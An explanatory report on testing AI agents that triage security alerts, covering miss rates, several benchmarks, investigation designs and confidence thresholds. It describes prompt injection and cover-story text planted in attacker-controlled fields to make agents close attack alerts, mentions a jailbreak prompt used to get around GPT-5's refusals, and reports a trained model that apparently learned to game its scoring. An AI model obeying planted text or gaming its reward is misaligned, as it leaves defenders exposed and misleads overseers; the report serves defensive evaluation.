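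The share of attack alerts an agent closes (its miss rate) can differ from the share of attacks it misses entirely, because the second depends on how many alerts each attack raises and which ones the agent closes. If ten attacks raise two alerts each, an agent that closes one alert from every attack has a miss rate of 50% but still leaves an alert open for each attack. An agent that closes both alerts from five of the attacks has the same miss rate but misses those five attacks. Even an agent with a low miss rate can miss most attacks. If one noisy attack raises 90 alerts and ten quiet attacks raise one each, an agent that closes only the ten quiet alerts has a miss rate of 10% but misses ten of the eleven attacks.

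*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five standard approaches on a benchmark with this imbalance, and each missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of website scanning and only two concerned an intruder gaining administrator rights. An agent could close both of those alerts and still have a miss rate below 1%.

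Counting lost cases ignores delay. Canale counts an attack as kept if any of its alerts survives, however late. In the invented intrusion involving the accounts manager, an agent that closed the first four alerts and escalated the fifth would have lost no case, even though the intruder was copying the files by then. A useful test therefore also records which alert reached an analyst first, and when.

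### How far the simulated company can be trusted

Canale shows that capable models can dismiss a large share of attacks while clearing false alarms, but the rates may differ in a real security operations center.

The simulated company faces about 49 attacks a day, unrealistically many for 200 people, and more than half of its alerts come from attacks. This distorts any figure that depends on the base rate. The published precision figures imply that flash-lite closed 45 of the 49 false alarms and 36 of the 65 alerts containing attack events. In six of those 65, the attack events lay outside what the model saw. Of the alerts it closed, about 56% were therefore false alarms. With the same error rates, but only 1 in 1,000 alerts coming from an attack, that share would be about 99.94%.

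The sample is also small. Twelve of the 39 attacks were lost (31%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 48%. All 39 attacks come from one simulated run. The large effects are credible, but differences of two or three attacks between set-ups could easily be due to chance.

Other features of the simulation could make the results better or worse than in a real SOC. Every simulated system keeps complete logs, and reliable tables connect people to their devices and accounts. When Canale withheld the context about people and services, flash-lite caught 21% of all 73 attacks instead of 30%, with no change in false alarms. A real SOC with patchy records might do worse. But Canale wrote the harmless look-alikes as well as the attacks, and real harmless activity may be easier to tell apart from attacks. The test used general-purpose models with a fixed prompt, so it does not measure any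 commercial product. The same preprint also tested a more careful design, in which fixed rules first decide what the model may close, and this design missed far fewer attacks.

### Unfamiliar attacks and cover stories

A test made up of familiar attacks can badly understate the miss rate. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts from the simulation, first with correct examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model earns points for its answers. On 83 alerts from four attack types, the model closed 23% when its training had included those types. When Canale repeated the training without them, the model closed 86% of the same alerts.

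In five further runs without those types, some with changed training settings, the model missed between 43% and 71%. All six runs were worse than the 36% it missed before reinforcement learning. Longer training on correct examples, without reinforcement learning, reduced the share missed to 13%. These percentages depend heavily on one kind of attack, because 56 of the 83 alerts concerned emergency access used without an emergency. Even so, a maker who tested only on attack types from the training data would have found the 23% and seen no sign of the 86%.

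The scoring may explain this. The model gained 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 point for closing an attack. Sending an alert to review earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it was harmless. If the chance of an attack is p, closing earns 1 − 2p on average and review earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. A model that had learned this rule would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. Canale treats this explanation as unproven. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 5 helped in one run but not in another.

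Attackers can also write part of the evidence, since they choose their own commands and file names and may have to enter a justification for using special access. Canale first added fixed instructions, such as "classify as benign", to these fields. Flash-lite closed only one attack because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none.

Canale then had another model play an attacker who wrote new text, saw only the verdict and tried again. Flash-lite had already closed 19 of 46 suitable attacks without any added text. Within eight attempts, the attacker got it to close 15 of the other 27. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 attacks without added text and another 4 on the attacker's first attempt. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a debugging session that the engineering team had supposedly authorised for an urgent fix, so a maker who tests only for planted instructions will not find this weakness.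 Real intruders will seldom see an agent's verdict, which gives them less chance to learn from failed attempts, but the attacker had no feedback when it got Gemini 4 to close the extra 4.

### A small benchmark with much better scores

Other published results look far more reassuring. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (March 2026), Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues tested how well language models tell attack alerts from harmless ones. They split two public collections of recorded network traffic into pieces of about 10,000 packets and ran two common detection tools on them to produce alerts. A model received one alert and the matching piece of traffic, which it could examine with analysis software, and had to classify the alert as a "true positive" or "false positive".

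There were 135 alerts. One set had 50 from attacks and 50 harmless, while the other had 5 from attacks and 30 harmless.

| Model | Attacks caught, set of 100 | Harmless alerts recognised, set of 100 | Attacks caught, set of 35 | Harmless alerts recognised, set of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
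| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

GPT-5 caught 96% of the attacks in one set and 80% in the other, but the 80% is very weak evidence because the second set had only five attacks. The 95% confidence interval for that catch rate is about 28% to 99%, so the true miss rate could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 70%. All four models caught four of the five attacks, including a model that got more than half of the harmless alerts wrong.

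A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts also makes needless escalations look like a small problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught all 50 attacks and wrongly flagged 4 of the 50 harmless alerts, or 8%. If 1 in 1,000 alerts were an attack, that rate would mean about 80 needless escalations for each attack alert. GPT-5 made no errors on 80 harmless alerts, but its true error rate could still be as high as 3.7%, which would mean about 165 needless escalations a day in a SOC with 4,500 daily alerts.

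The alerts are probably easier than those many SOCs receive. They come only from network traffic, and the attacks include floods of requests, password guessing and scanning, which tend to leave obvious patterns. There are no ambiguous alerts, such as those about a traveller's sign-in or a newly registered phone. Jajodia and colleagues also separated attack traffic from harmless traffic before generating the alerts, so a model could do well by checking whether a piece of traffic contained any attack at all. That shortcut may fail on a busy company network. And since the model receives the relevant recording, the test doesn't measure whether it would have found the right evidence by itself.

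Some of the security material triggered policy-violation errors in GPT-5, so Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak prompt (text designed to get around a model's safety rules) to make it complete every task. A company's triage agent will presumably run without one, so its makers need to decide what happens to an alert that the model refuses to examine. The safe choice is to escalate it.

A separate part of the benchmark tested models on 229 questions about 25 practice incidents from online platforms that train security analysts. GPT-5 correctly answered an average of about 81% of the questions per incident, but got every answer right in only 5 of the 25 incidents. It correctly answered 92% of the questions about data theft and 90% of those about scouting, but 67% of those about how the intruder first got in. Answering a question differs from deciding whether to close an alert, and some of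 these groups contain only about a dozen questions. Still, weakness at first entry would matter most in triage, because an alert at that stage gives the SOC the longest warning.

### What to ask a maker for

A buyer should first ask for four counts instead of a percentage: attack alerts closed, attack alerts escalated, harmless alerts closed and harmless alerts escalated. The maker should explain how the testers knew which alerts came from attacks. Attacks the testers ran themselves are better evidence than analysts' verdicts, especially if the analysts had already seen the agent's answer. The counts should also include refusals, time-outs and "inconclusive" results, each counted as closed or escalated according to what the product would have done with the alert.

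The attack counts should then be split by attack type and by stage, with the raw numbers shown, because a buyer who sees only "100%" can't tell that it means two of two. A result based on hundreds of scanning alerts doesn't show how the system handles alerts about stolen passwords or new administrator accounts.

The maker should list each test attack's alerts in time order, showing which ones the agent closed and when the first one reached an analyst. This reveals any attacks that analysts never saw. If the maker can supply only a total for all attack alerts, the buyer cannot tell whether the agent closed some alerts from many attacks that still reached an analyst, or every alert from several attacks.

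Some of the attack types should be new to the system, meaning the maker did not train the system on them, use them to write the agent's instructions or include them among the past cases the agent can look up. The maker should report the results for these attacks separately, over several runs, and for the same model version and settings that the buyer will use. A few of the attacks should include a believable cover story in the fields an intruder controls.

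The buyer should apply the maker's miss rate to its own alert volume and base rate. A SOC with 4,500 alerts a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is a real attack, receives about 1,640 attack alerts a year. An agent with the 36% miss rate of Gemini 4 in the simulation would close about 585 of them. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would close about 58. Few SOCs know their true base rate, because their confirmed attacks exclude the ones they dismissed. The confirmed share is therefore a minimum, and the buyer should repeat the calculation with a base rate several times higher.

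## What an investigation must show before an alert is closed

A miss rate shows what share of attack alerts a triage agent closed, but not why it closed them. Tsegai and colleagues, who found that five standard approaches each missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts, also kept transcripts of every investigation, including what each agent searched for, what it found and what it concluded. In these transcripts, agents closed alerts because a search found nothing, changed correct verdicts to wrong ones on review, and required no more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it.

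The benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of published logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The logs contain routine activity and a staged attack, with labels for the attack events. An agent receives one alert and must escalate or dismiss it. It can search for other alerts by rule, machine and time, look up activity by user or network address, count alerts and look for unusual patterns, but it cannot see the labels. The agent has to work out what to look for, whereas Jajodia and colleagues gave their models the relevant recording.

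All five approaches used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack.

| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 | 91 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in the light of the last result | 5 | 116 |
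| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 122 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers its own checking questions | 10 | 158 |

The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct were calculated from the published scores. More computing did not reduce the number of missed attacks. Direct-Prompt used about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per alert and missed the fewest attacks, while Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 and missed the most. The evidence was usually available, since at least one approach escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts using the same model and logs.

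### Empty searches taken as signs of safety

ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The gap was similar for Self-Refine (96.2% against 37.6%) and Direct-Prompt (80.0% against 27.6%). On harmless alerts, finding no records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, because the agents dismissed nearly all of those alerts anyway.

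A search can easily find nothing new during an attack. Many of the attack alerts came from a program that requests thousands of guessed web addresses to find out which ones exist. Each alert names one address, and the program tries each address only once, so an agent that searches for that address finds only the request that triggered the alert. A search for the computer that sent the request would have found all of the program's requests. Tsegai and colleagues traced a missed attack in a later test to this mistake.

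Across the five approaches, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) came from the attack. The share in the whole sample was 18.0%, so finding no records was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. Closures that followed at least one successful search were more reliable, with 391 wrong and at least 3,458 right, an error rate of about 10% at most.

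These figures show an association. Some attack alerts may be harder to investigate, which would produce both empty searches and wrong verdicts. But dismissals also rose with the number of empty searches. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty and only 11.9% after two empty ones. Nobody would notice this pattern in a real SOC, where attacks are so rare that almost every closure after an empty search would be right.

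### When the logs themselves are missing

The searches in ALERT-BENCH ran on complete logs. In a working SOC, a search may also find nothing because the records never arrived. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that a fault in Microsoft's internal monitoring software left gaps in the logs of several cloud services from 2 September 2024. The gaps affected sign-in records from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and security alerts in Sentinel, its SIEM. Microsoft noticed the fault on 5 September, needed another two weeks for a partial workaround, and could not recover some of the data. An agent checking an employee's recent sign-ins during those weeks might have found none from abroad even if there had been several.

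Short delays cause the same problem more often. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* describes a detection rule that runs every five minutes and examines the last five minutes. If an event reaches the SIEM two minutes late, the first run can happen before it arrives, and the next run can exclude it as too old. Google's *Understand rule detection delays* describes logs in Google's SIEM that arrive too late for a rule's first run and are processed about four hours later. Fast triage makes this worse. Elastic's workflow typically closes an alert within a minute of its creation, when some related records may not have arrived.

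Microsoft says Sentinel can keep health records that show whether a log source is delivering data and whether a rule found nothing or did not run. But *Monitor the health of your data connectors* explains that possibly temporary errors enter these records only after lasting more than 60 minutes. A failing source can therefore look healthy for the first hour. A more direct check is the time of the newest record. If a company's sign-in log normally gains entries every few seconds and the latest one is forty minutes old, an empty search of the past half-hour does not show that there were no sign-ins. A partial loss like the one in 2024 is harder to spot because some records keep coming, so the check should also compare the number of records with the usual number for that hour.

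A language model can account for a missing check only if the software around it reports that the check is missing. D3 Security's blog post *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day* points out that a failed query and one that finds nothing can both reach the model as the same empty result. The company recommends recording "checked, not found" and "not checked" as different values. D3 sells triage software, but its argument applies to any system of this kind. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should decline to act, similarly requires an agent to report the failure and state that it cannot produce a reliable result if a tool it needs keeps failing and there is no other way to get the answer.

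Agents often fall short of that standard. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks such as refunding a charge, where the agent should act only after checking certain facts. The researchers made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the tasks. Three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash) still acted in 66 of 129 runs, and in 65 of those 66 they had queried the tool that should have supplied the record. Explicitly warning the models that missing evidence does not imply safety only reduced the number of actions from 66 to 62.

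Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 300 tasks in which rules forbade the requested action, such as a payment above the approver's limit. GPT-6-Luna took the forbidden action in 3.0% of tasks and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 5.3% when all the facts were available. These shares rose to 21.0% and 33.3% when critical facts were hidden. The higher figures overstate the effect because each task was run several times with different facts hidden, and a single failure counted against the whole task. GPT-6-Luna failed in 7.9% of a task's runs on average. When the models could ask a separate audit tool for the hidden facts, they took the forbidden action in 3.0% and 15.3% of tasks.

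The two experiments suggest that adding a reminder to an agent's instructions does little to prevent mistakes caused by missing logs, and that giving the agent a second way to obtain the facts works better. Neither experiment involved security alerts, though, and closing an alert is more routine than making a payment.

### Second looks that made verdicts worse

In ALERT-BENCH, having the agent check its own work introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong.

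Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised the number of harmless alerts sent to analysts from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification often turned escalations into dismissals, which cut the number of attack alerts escalated from 121 of 225 to 67. The second result is far worse for a SOC that lets an agent close alerts, because the review dismissed attacks the agent had already found.

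Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving a new record, by reinterpreting the same evidence and its own earlier reasoning. A review is more likely to help if it adds a fact that the first investigation lacked.

The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one. The five approaches made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation. Counting only searches that returned records, ReAct averaged 0.92 before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and three other approaches also averaged fewer before a dismissal. This partly repeats the finding on empty searches, since an agent that dismisses alerts when it finds nothing will have found fewer records before its dismissals. A SOC still needs the opposite pattern, because an analyst can correct a needless escalation in minutes but may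 never see a wrong closure.

### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct these faults. It divides an investigation among three language-model agents and one ordinary program. One of their examples is a harmless alert, triggered when a user named Rebecca Blake logged in to a mail server from a computer inside the network.

An investigating agent called the Strategist decides what to search for. The Executor program runs each search and adds the result to a record that no agent can overwrite. It marks every search as successful, empty or failed, so an outage is no longer mistaken for a search that found nothing. After at most five searches, the Strategist must give a verdict and cite the entries that support it. In the example, the Strategist found seven log-ins in three minutes, attributed them to a script, and classified the alert as an attack.

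A second agent, the Adversary, then looks for faults in the verdict. It can read the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning, which makes it less likely to repeat it. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that a particular fact is missing. Here it replied that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same log-ins, and that the record contained no failed log-ins or connections from outside.

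A third agent, the Judge, weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It can decide the case or order another round of searches, up to three rounds in all. The test for closing an alert is stricter than for escalating it. The Judge's instructions require either evidence that explains the activity as harmless or an alert whose own content shows no sign of attack tools, scouting or unusual behaviour. Finding no related threats in the searches is not enough by itself. In the example, the Judge overruled the Strategist and closed the alert.

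AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) when run on the same 1,247 alerts with the same model. It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), of which only 12 were harmless. The escalated share is high mainly because attacks made up 18% of the sample. In a SOC with 4,500 alerts a day and very few attacks, the same error rate on harmless alerts would produce about 53 needless escalations a day. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

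AIDA also ran more searches before closing an alert than before escalating one, averaging 4.79 and 2.27 respectively. It never gave a final verdict on an attack alert without retrieving at least one record. Ten attack investigations included a search that returned no records, and AIDA wrongly closed four of them.

### How far to trust the 3.1%

The sample is mostly website scanning, which makes AIDA look better than it is. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced all but five of the attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a fixed instruction to escalate only alerts from those rules would have missed fewer attack alerts than AIDA and escalated fewer harmless ones. Writing that instruction would have required knowing in advance how the alerts would turn out, but its success shows that the 3.1% mostly measures how AIDA handles two noisy kinds of website scanning.

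The other five attack alerts came from the two rarest phases of the attack, and AIDA missed four of them: all three about scanning for network services and one of the two about administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but in a staged intrusion these are the alerts a SOC most needs to catch. Some may not have been recognisable as attacks from the alert alone. Three of AIDA's seven misses were identical to harmless log lines except for the time and a process number.

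The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. The final instructions tell the Strategist that in scanning and single-step events, the alert's own content may be the only sign of an attack. This advice is sound and happens to suit nearly all of the attack alerts. With the same instructions, AIDA missed only 1 of about 20 attack alerts in a second recorded scenario, which included password cracking and data theft. That is encouraging, but with so few attacks, the true miss rate there could be as high as about 25%.

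In a further experiment, researchers removed parts of AIDA and ran each version on 300 of the alerts, including 54 from the attack. The published rates imply these counts.

| Version | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
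| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as few attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The Judge's measurable contribution was to prevent needless escalations. Adding the Adversary to the Strategist and Judge produced no statistically significant gain. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always correctly, each time closing an alert that the Strategist would have escalated. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had dismissed, and with GPT-4.1 it never triggered a second round.

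AIDA had most of its advantage in catching attacks before any challenge took place. The experiment cannot show whether that advantage came from the Strategist's instructions, the larger number of searches, the labelled record of empty and failed searches, or some mixture of these. A SOC with a small budget should start with those features and add a challenger later if its own tests show a benefit.

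The choice of model mattered even more. With the full AIDA design and the same 300 alerts, Gemma4 31B missed none of the 54 attack alerts but escalated 31 harmless ones. Qwen3.5 9B missed 4, Llama 3.1 70B missed 13, GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 and Llama 3.1 8B missed 49. Model size did not predict performance, since the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model missed fewer attacks than the 70B and 120B models. A SOC that changes its agent's model therefore has to rerun its tests, even if nothing else changes.

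Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for human analysts, not as a system that makes decisions on its own, and recommend human review for high-impact decisions. Their results make this a reasonable position. The experiments give good reason to require more evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it, but they don't justify expecting a 3% miss rate on a different network.

### A closure checklist

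AIDA's test for closure could be stricter still. The Judge closed the alert about Rebecca Blake because the record held no failed log-ins and nothing that linked the account to an attack. An intruder with her password, working from a computer inside the network, would have left the same record. The mail program was a plausible explanation, but nobody had checked it. The alert was harmless, but the investigation had not shown that. One more search, to see whether she had used that computer every day for the past month, would have given the Judge evidence to rely on.

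A SOC can prevent such closures by requiring every investigation record to include four things. The table applies them to the alert from the invented intrusion that was raised when an accounts manager's account registered a new phone to approve sign-ins.

| Requirement | What the record contains | Example: the new phone | What prevents closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources reached | Every log needed for this type of alert, whether the query worked, and the time of the newest entry | The sign-in log, the list of company phones and the help-desk system all responded with current data | A needed source failed, or its entries stop before the event |
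| Searches run | The exact terms and period of each search and the number of results, including zero | Her sign-ins for the past 30 days, and all activity from the address that registered the phone | The agent searched only for a detail that would appear once in any case |
| Positive evidence of a harmless cause | A record that explains this event and that an intruder in the account could not have written | The phone's serial number matches one that IT staff handed to her in person | The explanation is a guess, or comes from text typed under the same account |
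| Gaps left open | Each unanswered question and whether the answer could change the verdict | Nobody has confirmed the trip that would explain the foreign sign-in six hours earlier | Any gap that could change the verdict |

In this example the first three requirements could all be met and the alert should still stay open, because of the unexplained sign-in.

The evidence needed to meet the third requirement depends on the kind of harmless alert. For a false alarm, where the detection itself was wrong, a file's digital fingerprint may be enough. For a correct match on legitimate activity, the agent needs a record that the employee was entitled to act, such as a travel booking or an approved change to a server. The record should come from outside the affected account, where an intruder cannot plant a cover story like those in Canale's simulation.

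Engineers should write the list of required sources and searches for each type of alert in advance. The agent may add searches but not leave any out. Ordinary software should then check the list and stop the agent from closing the alert if a required query failed or never ran. Instructions to the model are a useful addition. AIDA's Strategist had such instructions and did well, but the warning that Lin and colleagues tested had no clear effect. In the same study, giving the agents all the relevant tool results in one package reduced unsupported actions from 66 to 45 in 129 runs, though the effect was clear for only one of the three models. A well-organised record helps the model, but the software check is still needed, and the model must not be able to override it. A high stated confidence should not override it either, since the Strategist gave its wrong verdict on Rebecca Blake a confidence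 of 0.95.

The checklist will leave more alerts open, and an outage could leave many more. Suppose a SOC gets 4,500 alerts a day, one in five needs the sign-in log, and that log fails for six hours. About 225 alerts would then fail the first requirement, which is more than 37 hours of work at ten minutes each. The agent can hold most of them and repeat its searches when the log is back. But each held alert needs a deadline, because the invented intruder also took six hours to get from the first sign-in to the new phone. Alerts that could mean an intruder already has administrator rights should go to an analyst at once, with a note of what the agent could not check.

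Before letting an agent close alerts, buyers can test whether it detects missing evidence. D3 Security suggests making a data source unreachable in the middle of a demonstration and watching what the agent does. The best alert to use is one the agent has just closed correctly with the source available, so that only the evidence changes. A harder test leaves the source connected but stops new records from reaching it, and an agent that checks only whether the connection works will close the alert again.

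## Setting the confidence threshold for closing or escalating

An alert can pass every check on its investigation and still come from an attack. To deal with this, many triage products have the agent state its benign confidence, the probability that the alert is harmless, and close the alert when that reaches a closure threshold. Elastic's default threshold is 0.85, while Canale used 0.7 in the main simulation and 0.9 in a stricter version. A SOC can calculate its own threshold from the costs of a review and a missed attack, and with plausible costs the result is far stricter than any of these.

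### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, R the cost of an analyst's review, and L the expected loss from closing an attack alert. Escalating the alert costs R. Closing it has an expected cost of p × L, since closing a harmless alert costs nothing. Closing is therefore cheaper only when p is below R ÷ L.

Suppose a review costs $20 and wrongly closing an attack alert costs $200,000. Closing an alert without review saves money on average only if the chance that it is an attack is below 20 ÷ 200,000, or 1 in 10,000, so the agent needs a benign confidence above 0.9999. A threshold of 0.90 lets the agent close alerts with a 1 in 10 chance of being an attack, 1,000 times that limit. Closing one of these saves $20 but adds an expected loss of $20,000. With a $20 review, a threshold of 0.90 makes sense only if a missed attack costs about $200 or less, and 0.85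 only if it costs about $133 or less. These calculations treat the agent's confidence score as a true probability, which it often isn't.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a slightly different formula. They divide the cost of a false alarm by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed attack, because they count no review cost when an escalated alert turns out to be real. With the dollar figures above, the two formulas give almost the same limit.

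One test of the rule used a public set of labelled network records and treated a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Under that assumption, the rule escalates any record with an attack probability of at least 9.1%. At this threshold, one simple classifier missed 2,286 attacks and raised 20,396 false alarms. At a 50% threshold it missed 23,693 attacks and raised 12,959 false alarms, and at 70% it missed 32,490 and raised 9,285. A second classifier missed 77 attacks at 9.1% and 27,400 at 50%.

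The 9.1% set-up also used recalibrated probabilities, so the lower threshold may not explain all of the improvement. Its safety rule, which escalated any record with a probability between 45% and 55%, had no effect because those records were already above the threshold. The simulation involved no analysts, but it still shows how much a conventional cut-off of 50% or 70% can cost, even when a missed attack costs only ten times as much as a false alarm.

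### Later alerts and limited staff

L is the extra loss from closing this particular alert, which may be much less than the cost of a breach. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a later alert will expose the intruder, and that the delay costs $2,000. In the other 5% of cases, the loss is the full $200,000. L is then 0.95 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 200,000, or $11,900, and the limit rises to about 1 in 595. This limit is about 17 times higher than before, but it still requires a benign confidence of about 0.998.

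The chance that a later alert will catch an attack is easy to overestimate, because the same agent will usually judge that alert too. In Canale's simulation, Gemini 4 left at least one alert open for 27 of the 39 detected attacks, or 69%. The share can't have been higher among attacks for which it had already closed one alert. Using 69% instead of 95% moves the limit back to about 1 in 3,200.

Analysts may also miss attacks during review. If they recognise only 80% of them, a review prevents 80% of the loss on average, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 rises to 1 in 8,000. This matters much less than the chance of catching the attack later.

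The $20 price per review applies only if the SOC can buy another review whenever it wants one. Ten analysts can do about 340 ten-minute reviews a day. If a SOC with that staff gets 4,500 alerts a day and the cost rule calls for escalating 1,000 of them, it can still review only the 340 riskiest, so its staffing determines the threshold. The SOC can then use the cost rule to check whether it has enough analysts. If the least risky alert they have time to review has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack, closing the next one saves $20 but adds an expected loss of nearly $200. In that case, the SOC should hire more people or reduce the number of alerts its rules produce.

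### Average risk and risk at the threshold

The cost rule applies to each alert, but a triage agent's error rate is an average over all its closures. That average can look safe even when the agent closes many alerts it should have escalated.

Suppose an agent ranks a million alerts from safest to riskiest, and 100 of them come from attacks. These counts are invented. The SOC first considers closing the safest half, then a larger share. Each review costs $20, and each missed attack alert costs $200,000.

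| Share of alerts closed | Attack alerts closed | Average risk per closure | Risk of the alerts added in this step | Review cost saved in this step | Expected loss added in this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250,000 | $10 million | $0.4 million |
| 80% | 8 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| 95% | 38 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $3 million | $6 million |
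| 99% | 70 | about 1 in 14,100 | 1 in 1,250 | $0.8 million | $6.4 million |

The threshold should be set so that the agent closes somewhere between 80% and 95% of alerts, stopping where the next alert to be closed has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. Going from 80% to 95% costs twice as much as it saves, and going from 95% to 99% costs eight times as much. The average risk is a poor guide to the threshold because it stays below 1 in 10,000 in every row, even at 99%.

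A risk-coverage curve plots average risk against the share of alerts closed. If a score ranks alerts well, the curve stays low until most alerts are closed. The curve helps compare two scores, but to choose a threshold the SOC has to divide the extra attacks by the extra closures at each step, as the table does. A random sample of all closed alerts estimates only the average risk, and finding rare misses this way takes a very large number of reviews.

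### What calibration error measures

A benign confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often alerts with that score are harmless. For example, about 95% of alerts scored 0.95 should be harmless. Testers measure calibration by grouping alerts with known outcomes by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that were harmless. The table shows an invented test set of 10,000 alerts with an unusually high share of attacks.

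| Average benign confidence | Alerts | Harmless alerts | Observed share harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 7,000 | 6,510 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size. Here it is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 0.034. Most researchers would call that good, but it is 340 times the attack probability that the cost rule allows in the $200,000 example. A score with errors this large cannot distinguish an alert that is safe to close from one that is a hundred times too risky.

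A calibrated score may also be useless. If 1 alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, an agent that gives every alert a benign confidence of 0.9999 has no calibration error, but it cannot tell attacks from harmless alerts. Testers therefore also measure ranking, usually with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen harmless alert gets a higher benign confidence score than a randomly chosen attack alert. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

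Rare alert types can be badly miscalibrated without changing the calibration error of the whole test set. Suppose 100 of the 7,000 alerts in the last row concern new administrator accounts, and 60 of those 100 come from attacks. Their benign confidence is 0.95, but only 40% are benign. The overall calibration error is still 0.034, because the calculation averages these 100 alerts with the other 6,900 in the row.

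### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters were asked for a percentage. The models gave almost the highest possible confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of similar size on four sets of general-knowledge and exam questions. Stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.433. When asked to rate a given answer, the models gave a plausible wrong answer nearly as much confidence as a correct one.

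Larger models can have the same problem on security alerts. Canale measured stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite also scored 0.25, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

Searching for evidence may add to the overconfidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that evidence tools such as web search systematically make agents too confident. A triage agent's log searches serve a similar purpose, so a SOC should test whether the agent's confidence rises with the number of searches even when its verdict is wrong.

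A second agent's opinion can help correct needless escalations without helping to catch missed attacks. In the AIDA system built by Tsegai and colleagues, the Adversary scored how strongly the evidence counted against the first verdict. The score was at least 0.8 for the 31 verdicts that the Judge overturned, all of them needless escalations, and at most 0.2 for the other 1,216. Those 1,216 included the seven missed attacks, so a threshold on this score would not have caught them. The Judge was designed to weigh the evidence rather than use either agent's confidence as a cut-off.

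Software can also read confidence from token probabilities, which the model assigns to each piece of text it might write next. If the model gives "benign" a probability of 0.97, the confidence score is 0.97. This works only if the model's provider makes the probabilities available. In Kim and Kang's tests, token probabilities had an average calibration error of about 0.31, which was lower than the error for stated confidence but still large.

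Token scores also depended heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang kept each answer the same and changed only the text before it, and the average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which kind of confidence was better calibrated. A SOC that edits its agent's instructions therefore has to check the score again, even if the verdicts stay the same. When an agent argues at length that an alert is harmless before giving its verdict, "benign" is very likely to be the next word, so its probability may show only that the verdict fits the argument.

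### Agreement between runs

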